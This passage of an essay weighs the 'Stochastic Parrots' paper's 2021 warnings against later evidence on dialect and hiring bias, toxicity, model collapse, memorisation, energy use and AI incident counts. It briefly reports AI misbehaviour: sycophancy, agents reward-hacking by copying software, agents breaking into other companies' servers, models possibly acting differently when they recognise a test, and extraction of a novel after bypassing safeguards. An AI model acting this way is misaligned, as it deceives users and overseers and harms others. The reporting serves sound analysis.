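Hofmann and colleagues also set up imaginary trials in which a tweet was the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in the dialect and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the dialect writers and 22.8% of the others. No court works like this, and a model might give less weight to dialect if it had a full case file. Still, only the way people wrote could have caused the difference.

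The larger models in the study processed the dialect better but showed more bias against the people who used it. This counts against the expectation that bias fades as models become more competent.

Human feedback didn't reduce the bias against the dialect much either. Volunteers had rated each adjective from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The adjectives that GPT-3 linked to African Americans averaged −0.22. For GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, the average was 1.05. For writers of the dialect, the average rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers train models to avoid the kinds of racism they know about but don't test for other kinds.

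Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same prejudice. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate dialect and standard English versions of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three rated the standard English versions more favourably, with medium-sized gaps for traits such as how articulate the tweet was. The gaps generally grew when a model saw both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. The increase matters because an employer or landlord usually has to choose between people.

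In these comparisons, telling the model which dialect each tweet was in often made the bias worse. This may not contradict the idea that models' prejudice is hidden when a prompt makes the subject obvious, because Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect, whereas the earlier researchers had named the people. Developers may have trained their models to describe African Americans positively without doing the same for African American English. Training one model further to give both versions equal scores reduced the gap for some traits and increased it for others.

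*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, for dialect bias in housing. It used 260 sentences, each in four kinds of English, and measured which adjectives the models linked to a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which educated Nigerians use in formal settings, did better than standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became more personal. The models seem to respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to who speaks it. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, though two native speakers checked them. The study measured word probabilities, not decisions about real tenants.

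### Names on job applications

Audits that signal race through an applicant's name give a very different result. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applications created for real American job adverts. The two applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was typical of either Black or White Americans.

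| Model | Release | Difference in invitation rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 in favour of White names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | no clear difference |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | no clear difference |

The gap for GPT-3.5-turbo was slightly larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human employers at 108 large American companies. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, two showed weaker signs of doing so, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favoured women, one by 5.8 points.

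Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training caused the reversal. They didn't test this, but web text can hardly have changed enough between 2023 and 2024 to explain it. A White applicant who misses an interview because of such a gap has still been discriminated against. But Bender and colleagues predicted that models would amplify the outlook of dominant groups, and on this measure the later models don't.

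Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found similar results with a larger set of tasks in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, where the models ranked four applicants, they could rule out an average penalty of more than about 0.05 places. Their tests were not precise enough to rule out a penalty of that size in lending or emergency care.

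Models might behave well when they recognise a test. When the four applications were identical apart from the name, the models always ranked them equally. When asked openly what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used applications of differing quality, which made the purpose less obvious. When asked the same question about these, the models mentioned such a test in only 2% of their answers. Vohra and Ravikiran still found no demographic effect. Being listed first raised an applicant by about 0.11 places, which was at least as large as any demographic effect on the rankings.

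Other cues can still produce large gaps. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open-weight models and found that they gave non-White candidates much lower scores when the job advert used coded language that hinted at exclusion. Assertive language in the advert lowered women's scores. These gaps came mainly from a label in the prompt that stated the candidate's group. Real applications seldom include such a label, but a company could easily build a system that adds one from its records.

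These results make sense if developers have mostly fixed the kinds of bias that people test for. Researchers have been sending out identical CVs with different names since at least 2004, so this is an obvious test for a developer to run. Fewer people test for dialect bias. Most applicants write their CVs in standard English, so this bias is more likely to affect people whose informal writing a model reads, such as tenants who message a letting agent.

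None of these studies measured what happened to real applicants. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all of the largest American companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The judge didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated, and the claims are about screening algorithms in general, which aren't necessarily language models. Bender and colleagues were right that this kind of harm is hard to see, because a rejected applicant can't find out what would have happened under another name.

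### Openly abusive text

Post-training has changed abusive language more than it has changed hidden bias. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) compared models trained only to predict text with versions of the same models also trained to follow instructions. Given an offensive prompt, the models without instruction training tended to reply offensively, sometimes with text that a classifier rated more than 98% likely to be toxic. Instruction training lowered these scores substantially, in some cases by over 30%.

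Instruction-trained models can still produce toxic text. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) gave four small ones prompts from a data set chosen as a stress test, and between 33.7% and 39.5% of the replies were toxic. These figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user will meet abuse, because most people don't write such prompts and the models were much weaker than the leading commercial ones. Automatic toxicity scores are also unreliable. Bender and colleagues had pointed out that one widely used scoring tool rated sentences as more toxic merely because they mentioned a marginalised group.

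The 2021 prediction is a good description of models trained only to predict text. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discussed removing abusive words from the training data and explained why a list of banned words would miss a lot. It did not discuss further training a model on people's judgements of its replies, which has worked better against insults than against prejudice that people don't notice.

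### Keeping up with changing views

Bender and colleagues feared "value-lock", in which models would keep repeating old attitudes after society had moved on. They gave the example of the Black Lives Matter movement, during which Wikipedia's editors covered more shootings of Black people and rewrote articles about earlier ones. A model trained before those edits would have learned the older framing. Because training was so expensive, they thought it "likely isn't feasible for even large corporations" to retrain models fully and often enough to keep up.

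Large companies have replaced their models frequently. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in just over a year, with several versions in between. Companies rarely reveal whether they trained a new version from scratch or continued training an old one, so the narrow claim about full retraining is hard to check. But the broader forecast that cost would leave people with outdated models was wrong.

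The mistake wasn't about the cost of each training run, which rose enormously. GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Companies kept paying because so many people wanted the product. A forecast of computing costs therefore depended on how useful the models would become, and a critic who expected little from them would have had no reason to think anyone would keep spending that much.

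Retraining on newer text doesn't ensure that a model's attitudes are up to date, however, because that text may contain the same old prejudices. The hidden stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found in models trained on the modern web were closest to those that American students expressed in 1933.

The hiring results suggest that some attitudes can change quickly. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, released 14 months apart, favoured different groups. Bender and colleagues had suggested that fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, might keep a model current with carefully chosen data. That was a better guess than their main forecast, but fine-tuning gives a few companies a great deal of control over which attitudes their models express.

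Companies may also find it easier to change a model's attitudes than to make it represent the attitudes of more than one society. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) asked open-weight models to answer a questionnaire about moral values as people from 19 cultures would. Human answers varied a lot between cultures, especially about authority and loyalty, but many of the models gave much the same answers for every culture. The larger Mistral model came much closer to the human answers than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model did slightly worse than its smaller version. All the models matched Japanese answers poorly. Münker didn't test the leading commercial models and gave each model only a brief description of whom to imitate, so better instructions might have helped. The result still supports the 2021 claim that size doesn't guarantee diversity.

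### Training on machine-written text

Bender and colleagues also predicted that text from one generation of models would end up in the next generation's training data and reinforce its biases. Researchers now study a related problem called model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get worse or produce less varied output.

Rare things disappear first when language models are trained on other models' output. Suppose a phrase appears in one sentence in 1,000, and a model trained on human text reproduces it at that rate. If the next model learns only from 1,000 sentences generated by the first, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. If that happens, the phrase is lost for good unless someone adds more human text.

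Jarvis and colleagues argue that this particularly threatens languages and communities with little text online. These communities' words and views are already rare in the training data, and the communities can't easily afford to collect more. Cheap machine translation and writing tools could also produce web text in a small language faster than its speakers do, so a larger share of its text would be synthetic. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that machines had generated about 30% of web content by 2025.

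They also describe a theoretical model in which cutting error to a tenth takes ten times as much data. If 10% of the data is synthetic, the same reduction takes a hundred times as much. A large company might find that much English text, but nobody could find that much in a language with little text.

Their experiment is much weaker than their argument. They generated text in several languages with GPT-2, added it to the original sentences and measured how the model's predictions changed. The predictions changed most for Swedish and Polish, neither of which is especially short of text. GPT-2 also dates from 2019 and was trained mostly on English text. The researchers call the result preliminary.

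They report the case against their position fairly. The most dramatic collapses happened in experiments that replaced all the human text with synthetic text in each round, which nobody would do on purpose. If developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it, models can stabilise after some generations. One earlier paper suggested that people could train trillions of models before noticing any collapse, although it assumed far more data than smaller languages have.

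Models have continued to improve while the web has filled with their output, so model collapse hasn't stopped progress in English. But the 2021 prediction was about bias, and a model could get better at mathematics while getting worse at a dialect. To test for this, researchers could train two identical models on web text in one small language, one on text from before 2022 and the other on text from after, then see which better predicts new writing by speakers of that language.

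This problem becomes harder to manage as models become more competent, because people publish more model-generated text and developers find it harder to recognise and remove. Automatic detectors may also discard unusual human writing by mistake, much as filtering with the list of banned words removed LGBTQ pages.

### Memorised text

The prediction that models would leak training data has come true. In 2023 researchers spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word, some containing people's contact details.

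Researchers later recovered whole books from language models. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported that they had extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They extracted about 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without needing to bypass safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after 4%. Companies can therefore make extraction much harder, but a refusal doesn't show that the text is no longer in the model.

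The first major lawsuits over memorised text have been about copyright, whereas Bender and colleagues wrote about personal data. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case about the lyrics of nine songs. It held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics, and that these copies and the ones in ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright. OpenAI had argued that its models don't store particular texts and that users are responsible for what they ask for. The ruling was open to appeal.

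Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, as a famous book or song does, and a private person's address may appear only once. Extracting a bestseller from a model therefore doesn't show that someone could extract most people's details, though a leaked address can harm the person who lives there more than a leaked chapter harms a publisher. Jarvis and colleagues cite research suggesting that models tend to memorise more about under-represented groups, which would put those groups at greater risk.

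The models that recited Harry Potter word for word, which is about as close to parroting as a language model gets, could also write working software, so a model can both memorise text and be competent. Bender and colleagues reported that larger models leak more training data. Developers made models larger because this also made them better at other tasks, so in that respect progress made the leaks worse.

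### From one training run to billions of questions

The 2021 paper's figure of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide was an estimate for a procedure in which software tries out many designs for a translation model and keeps the best. Google had run the procedure, and Emma Strubell and her co-workers had to estimate its energy use from outside the company. In April 2021, a month after Bender and colleagues presented their paper, David Patterson and colleagues published a correction based on Google's records. They put the real figure at 3.2 tonnes, which is about 88 times lower and less than an average person causes in a year.

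Most of the difference arose because Google had tried out the designs on a small stand-in model, while the estimate assumed it had used a full-size one. The rest came from more efficient chips and data centres. Most of Patterson's team worked at Google, including Jeff Dean, who had complained to staff that the Stochastic Parrots draft overlooked work on efficiency. He had an obvious interest in a lower number. But Google's figure is more credible because the outside researchers didn't know what the company had run.

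In 2026, Jarvis and colleagues still used the old number, expressing it as the emissions of an average person over 60 years.

Patterson's paper also estimated that a single training run of GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly twice the figure it had corrected. The critics were right about the trend in energy use, though they chose a bad example of it.

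Even training GPT-3 took only a tiny fraction of the electricity that data centres use in a year. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. That would be enough to train GPT-3 more than 300,000 times. The report projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030.

Those totals include email, video streaming and everything else that runs in a data centre. The agency attributed almost half of the projected growth to servers with specialised chips, which mostly run AI. That would be roughly 250 extra terawatt-hours a year by 2030, though not all of it would go to language models.

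Answering one question uses very little energy. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text question to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a microwave oven uses in one second. Google chose what to measure, and the figure is a median, so it gives little information about the longest requests. An agent that works for hours uses far more energy, and so does generating video. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that making a five-second video can take more than 700 times as much energy as making a single image.

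But ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion questions a day by mid-2025. If each took as much energy as Google's typical question, answering them would use 600 megawatt-hours a day, and in just over two days would use as much electricity as training GPT-3 did. Over a year, it would use about 0.2 terawatt-hours. That is a very small part of what data centres use, so ordinary text chat can't explain most of AI's consumption.

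Bender and colleagues warned that the energy used to run a model "might greatly outweigh" the energy used to train it, and this calculation supports them. They didn't forecast total energy use, so they can't have got it wrong. But nearly all their numbers were about training, and they put environmental harm first without asking how many people would want to use the models.

Underestimating language models probably led the critics to understate the environmental harm they cared most about, even though the figure they quoted for training was far too high. Someone who thought the models succeeded only through tricks with linguistic form had little reason to expect hundreds of millions of weekly users, or companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on equipment to serve those users.

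## Which harms came to dominate, and who expected them

Bender and colleagues put environmental harm first among their concerns, but few people who follow AI news would. A different harm is dominant on each of four measures: the number of recorded incidents, the number of people reached, the severity of the outcomes, and the level of concern among governments and developers.

### Counting incidents

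The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near misses involving any kind of AI. People submit news stories and other reports, and editors group reports of the same event under one number. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1,828. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents added between May and July into ten groups.

| Group | New incidents |
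| --- | --- |
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and civic influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Fake sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, delusion or violence | 11 |
| Agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 |
| Decisions by public bodies and other institutions | 8 |
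| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Atherton warns readers not to treat these numbers as frequencies. He had seen reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, so he searched the local news for earlier cases. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Without those 14, political influence would drop from second place to a tie for sixth with two other groups.

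The count also weights every incident equally. One entry is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. Another is a scam in which someone used a fake picture of a missing puppy to ask its owners for a vet's fee. A later entry covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* introduces a tracker in which a language model has sorted 1,600 of the database's incidents by type of risk. In the tracker, deliberate misuse is the largest category, followed by failures of AI systems. The vast majority of the misuse is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Fraud's share of incidents rose every year between 2021 and 2025, while the share caused by systems that weren't capable or robust enough fell.

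The share of incidents caused by failures can fall even as the number of failures rises. If failures went from 40 of 100 incidents to 60 of 300, their share would halve while their number grew by half. The trend still fits the idea that harm moves towards deliberate use as AI gets better, since a scammer needs a tool that works. But it is weak evidence about language models, because the most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. "Stochastic Parrots" was about text, so it would be unfair to count a cloned voice as a harm it failed to predict.

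The ranking depends on how finely one sorts the incidents. The AI Incident Database has a smaller, machine-sorted set of 988. Among its seven broad categories, misuse leads with 283 incidents, followed by system failures with 261 and discrimination and toxic content with 219. Among the narrower categories, lack of capability or robustness, a type of system failure, has 253 incidents, more than the 193 for fraud, a type of misuse. Fraud, disinformation and surveillance make up 277 of the 283 misuse incidents, which leaves at most about six for cyberattacks and weapons.

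The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had a much larger total, about 17,629 incidents and hazards, in September 2026. Its monitoring software follows more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet. One September entry is a warning by China's minister of state security about AI and national security, so the total includes talk about harm as well as actual harm. The OECD also points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

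### Harms that never become incidents

Journalists need a specific event to report, and preferably a victim. A data centre's power use can rise from one year to the next without any such event. A tenant whom a model marked down for writing in a dialect doesn't know it, so reporters have nobody to interview. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some themes' share of coverage falls over time. That could happen even to a steadily growing harm if journalists got used to it.

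None of Atherton's ten groups covers energy use or other environmental damage. Data centres appear in the batch as the subject of propaganda, with one entry on invented stories about a data centre in Armenia and another on AI-generated pictures opposing data centres on Facebook pages run from Bangladesh. In the set of 988, environmental harm shares a category with job losses and concentration of power. That category and the one for overreliance on AI together contain only about 40 incidents.

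Even harms that leave written records are badly undercounted in the incident database. In the summer of 2026, Charlotin was adding about five court decisions a day to his database of invented citations, or roughly 460 in three months. The incident database has 19 entries for the same period in Atherton's group for legal, policy and news documents.

Epidemiologists have a similar problem, since the number of cases they record depends on who gets tested. TIME reports that Simon Mylius, whose work produced the machine classifications, is helping to adapt disease surveillance methods to interpret the reports. Until such methods work, the databases are best used to show that a kind of harm has happened at all.

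### People affected, worst outcomes and official attention

False answers probably reach the most people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. In OpenAI's own tests, 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses to ordinary kinds of question contained a major error. If someone gets 20 such responses a week and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one major error is 1 − 0.942²⁰, or about 70%. Most of these errors do no damage, and many people use weaker models that make more of them. By this measure, the critics' warning about misplaced trust in fluent text concerns the most widespread harm on their list.

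The worst outcomes that people have linked to language models so far are deaths. Relatives blame chatbots for them, and the companies deny responsibility. The incidents that Atherton grouped under chatbots include an allegation that ChatGPT helped a man plan a mass shooting at Florida State University and a report that an attacker in Finland used ChatGPT to plan a stabbing that injured three school pupils.

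Ranking incidents by severity is hard. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently read reports of the same ten incidents and rated ten kinds of harm in each. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The scale squares the gap between two ratings, so a disagreement of two steps counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Ten incidents is a tiny sample, but if experts agree this little about events that have already happened, a precise ranking of harms isn't very useful.

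The order changes again when incidents are sorted by type of damage. In *The Anatomy of Harmful AI*, a recount of about 1,400 incidents by the software company Paligo, physical safety ranks first with 20%, followed by financial loss with 16% and psychological harm with 14%. Physical safety ranks high partly because the database includes incidents involving robotaxis and other machines.

Governments and developers pay most attention to a different set of harms. Bengio and colleagues wrote their report with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it covers eight risks:

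- AI-generated content and criminal activity
- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- unreliable systems
- loss of control
- effects on jobs
- effects on people's autonomy

The 2025 edition had also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bias and environmental cost were central to the 2021 paper, which also discussed privacy briefly. Bengio and colleagues dropped all four topics to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, where evidence is thinnest, and left the broader concerns to other bodies such as a United Nations panel. They didn't drop bias or energy use because they judged them minor. Still, official attention is limited, and more of it now goes to dangers that depend on models being competent.

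Cyberattacks and weapons get two of the eight places, although they make up well under 1% of the 988 sorted incidents. This may be reasonable, because counting incidents can't rank a rare catastrophe. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that AI would help someone cause a pandemic that killed 10 million people, the average toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, but an incident database would most likely record no such deaths for centuries. These numbers are invented, and the real probability might be far lower. Ranking such a risk depends on judgements about what models can do and who might use them.

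The judgements also date quickly. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control with no clear way back. The break-in at Hugging Face the following July didn't refute this, because people regained control, but it makes their conclusion less reassuring. In November 2026 the database added another case, in which agents run by a safety-testing firm attempted exploits on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI.

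### The claim that every warning came true

On 17 March 2023 Bender and her co-authors held an online event, Stochastic Parrots Day, to mark two years since their paper was published. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, wrote on the event page that "many of the harms the paper has warned about and more" had occurred. Mitchell made a similarly modest claim, telling VentureBeat that "we hit on a lot of the things that are happening now".

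DAIR's first example was the exploitation of workers who filter hateful content. Gebru said at the event that she hadn't foreseen this at all, because she hadn't expected so much text to need moderating. DAIR's "and more" leaves room for it, but it should count as a harm the paper missed. Her reason also supports the suspicion that the critics underestimated how much people would use these models.

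An article in June 2026 made a much stronger claim, according to Latent Space's *The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true* (2026): every warning in the paper had now come true. The article reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. In the thread that thdr started there, a commenter quoted its five warnings:

1. Larger models would seem fluent but have no understanding of language.
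2. They would amplify the biases in their training data.
3. They would have an environmental cost.
4. Their data sets would be too large for anyone to audit.
5. They would concentrate linguistic and cultural power in the few companies able to train them.

Bender calls the first a description, so no later event could make it come true. The fourth was already true in 2021. The results on bias are mixed, since prejudice against dialects persists but several newer models favour Black applicants' names. The environmental warning did not include an amount. The fifth goes further than the paper's remarks about training costs and dominant viewpoints, though the concentration it describes does exist at the top of the market.

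The list also leaves out the statements that have aged worst: the assumption that synthetic answers to dangerous questions aren't credible, the forecast that even large corporations couldn't afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with social change, and the suspicion that large models had misled the field. Choosing the warnings afterwards makes it easy to list only those that were fulfilled.

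Another commenter pointed out that the paper raises what people now call model collapse as a possibility, while the article seemed to treat it as a fulfilled prediction. Admirers can count almost any harm that a paper says "might" or "could" happen as foreseen if it occurs, without anyone remembering a failed forecast if it doesn't.

ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion questions a day, so a kind of harm that follows one question in a billion would happen two or three times a day, or about 900 times a year. At that scale, a warning that something will happen somewhere comes true unless the thing is close to impossible. To be testable, a warning would need a date and a number, such as "by 2026, courts will have found invented citations in more than 1,000 cases".

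Mitchell's account of why she and her colleagues wrote the paper explains why it has no such numbers. She said at the 2023 event that language models had been about to take off and researchers had nothing to cite about the harms, so "we have to do this right now or that citation won't be there". An author with that aim has good reason to include every plausible harm and little reason to say which are unlikely. This is a good way to draw attention to a problem, but it doesn't produce predictions that anyone can score.

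A more informative test is whether the paper listed the harms that later seemed serious. Bengio and colleagues' eight risks can serve as a rough outside list of those harms. "Stochastic Parrots" covers at least part of four: criminal use of generated text, manipulation, unreliable output and loss of autonomy through automation bias. It doesn't discuss cyberattacks, jobs or loss of control, and its sentence on dangerous knowledge points away from biological weapons. But the report that lists the eight risks deliberately left out some of the critics' main subjects. If we add back the four that were in the 2025 edition, the paper covers about seven of twelve.

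### Researchers who expected more of the models

Whether four out of eight is a good score depends on how well other people predicted at the time. Three documents from 2019 to 2021 are useful for comparison because their authors thought models were more capable or worried more about where that capability might lead.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a version with 124 million parameters. It held back the full model, with 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It released larger versions in May and August, looked for signs of misuse, and published the full model in November. A month later, Bender and Koller found that GPT-2 could not add three and five.

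Fraud and impersonation now lead the incident counts, so OpenAI warned of a harm that did become very common, although fake video and cloned voices account for much of it. But OpenAI expected it too soon. When it released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its earlier decision to withhold the model might explain that, but anyone could download the model after the release, and no wave of machine-written news followed.

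OpenAI feared far more disinformation than actually followed, though it was fairly accurate about how credible GPT-2's text was. Its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10. But the covert campaigns that OpenAI caught years later mostly lacked readers rather than believable text. Seven years after GPT-2, Bengio and colleagues still described the use of AI for manipulation as "documented but not yet widespread". Bender and her co-authors made a similar mistake about extremist recruitment. Both groups overestimated how much a supply of text would achieve, despite their very different opinions of language models.

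Zachary Kenton and his colleagues at DeepMind published *Alignment of Language Agents* in March 2021, the same month Bender and her co-authors presented their paper. Kenton's group asked what could go wrong, without anyone meaning harm, if designers accidentally gave a language system the wrong objective. They discussed deception, manipulation, harmful content and "objective gaming", another term for reward hacking.

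OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o fits this account closely, and so do the agents that the company rewarded for copying software they were supposed to recreate. "Stochastic Parrots" describes nothing like either case, because it traces harm to the training text, the reader or a malicious user, and hardly ever to the objective. But Kenton and his colleagues defined a language agent as a system that can act only by producing text. They made the useful point that such a system could still be dangerous, but their definition left out tools. So they anticipated why the agents of July 2026 would misbehave, but not that those agents could break into another company's servers.

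DeepMind's *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Laura Weidinger and her colleagues, followed in December 2021. It lists 21 risks in six areas, from stereotypes and leaked personal data to job losses and energy use. It warns that false information could cause material harm in medicine or law, a more specific warning than anything in "Stochastic Parrots" about people who ask a model questions in good faith. It also lists the risk that models could help write code for cyberattacks, which is the clearest case of a major harm that Bender and her co-authors left out.

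None of the 21 risks listed by Weidinger and her colleagues is a model that attacks someone on its own initiative. MIT's categories grew out of their work, and the first six closely match their six areas. The MIT researchers had to add a seventh for failures of AI systems, including systems that pursue their own goals. It now has the second-largest number of incidents, but nearly all are ordinary malfunctions, many in machines that have nothing to do with language.

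Weidinger and her colleagues do much better than "Stochastic Parrots" on the rough test of the eight risks, since they at least mention every one except loss of control. But they listed 21 risks. A long list is likely to include more of the harms that occur, but it gives a government little help in deciding which to prepare for. They also didn't put probabilities on their risks, so someone could write an article claiming that all of their warnings had come true, too.

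Three documents can show what it was possible to foresee. Weidinger and her colleagues described the danger of attack code in 2021, so Bender and her co-authors didn't need hindsight from 2026 to think of it. But the documents can't show that Weidinger's team foresaw more because it had a higher opinion of the models. The team published more than a year after the "Stochastic Parrots" draft, when OpenAI had already released Codex, a model built to write code. Its members also worked at a company that was about to announce Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. And they drew on "Stochastic Parrots", which therefore deserves part of the credit for some of their successful predictions.

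The two DeepMind papers aren't independent, since Kenton and Weidinger each worked on both. All three documents came from companies that were building the models, which gave their authors better information but also a reason to believe the models were powerful. People still read these documents because parts of them turned out to be right. A fair sample would include everyone who credited language models with great ability at the time, including those whose predictions failed and who are no longer quoted.

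## Whether warnings about meaningless output crowded out other warnings

Even if Bender and colleagues were right about every harm they listed, they could still have left readers unprepared for others. For example, someone who has heard for years that chatbots make things up will probably check a citation, but may not hesitate to give an AI agent access to company files.

People have limited time and attention, so worrying about bias may leave them less of both for hacking. Any popular warning could have this effect. But only a warning that makes models sound incompetent could also persuade people that there is little else to prepare for, because they may wrongly conclude that a machine that understands nothing can't do much damage.

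### The charge

*Capabilities Denial* makes the charge most bluntly. It is a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry that AI could cause human extinction. GPT-4 wrote it on the instructions of a user who wanted a name for people who greatly understate the power of AI systems, and who wanted the public to see them as science deniers. The post includes some experts on AI bias in this group and criticizes them for treating AI's weaknesses as the main source of danger.

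It gives no examples and no evidence that anyone was less prepared as a result. Critics can reasonably warn that a system's weaknesses are dangerous, since Raji and colleagues documented many people whom faulty systems had harmed. But they are wrong to assume that the weaknesses will last, or that a system without them would be safe.

Dan Kagan-Kans argued more specifically in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) that much of the left considers basic questions about AI's capabilities settled because of a view he traced to Bender. He quoted four left-leaning magazines, including The Nation and N+1, that describe language models as machines that predict words or process patterns without real understanding. In his account, Bender knowingly holds a philosophical position that no improvement in the models could change, but the people who repeat it third-hand think they are describing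 what the models can do.

Kagan-Kans argued that believing AI is fake leads to inaction, because it leaves people nothing to do except expose the myth or wait for the bubble to burst. In autumn 2025, N+1 predicted that AI progress, "already slowing", would stall. Within weeks, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that Kagan-Kans considered a major advance. A reader who trusted N+1 would have had little reason to prepare for agents like those that broke into Hugging Face the following July.

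But he chose the quotations himself and didn't measure what readers believed or did. Some of his own reporting also counts against the complaint. He described Senator Bernie Sanders as alarmed about AI, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told him that constituents were worried about what AI could do and weren't dismissing it. The complaint has also come from within the left. In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*, a contributor to the socialist magazine wrote that "we're giving up a chance to shape" the technology by not engaging with it seriously.

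Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, make the case without appealing to party politics. They accept that the parrot image suited early language models, but not models that write out intermediate steps, test them and correct their errors. They worry that people who know little about the technology will underestimate it and so become more vulnerable to its risks. They also think the image might reduce demand for regulation.

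Thinking of a language model as a parrot probably makes people more vulnerable to some harms and less vulnerable to others. A lawyer who thinks of ChatGPT this way has good reason to check its citations, and a lonely user may be slower to believe that it loves him. The same belief could make an office worker careless about what an AI agent has permission to do. Kempt and Lavie discuss only the added risk, which they present as a possibility and don't test.

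The political scientist Yascha Mounk makes the broadest complaint in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, accusing much of the press of dismissing AI as incompetent, a stochastic parrot or economically unimportant. He calls the parrot argument hollow because a chatbot that quickly does work that used to take skilled people weeks will change the world, regardless of how it works. He worries as much about people missing AI's benefits as about them missing its dangers.

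Mounk's main example is an essay in The New Yorker by Jia Tolentino, who admitted that she had never used ChatGPT. But the passage he quotes is about bias, fabrication, loneliness and dependence, all of which researchers have since studied and partly confirmed. Mounk concedes that chatbots invent quotations. A writer who knows very little about a system's abilities can still be right about some of the harm it does.

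### The critics' replies

The Stochastic Parrots critics were arguing about attention well before most of these accusations. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that cited the critics' 2021 paper. According to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the letter called for every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't.

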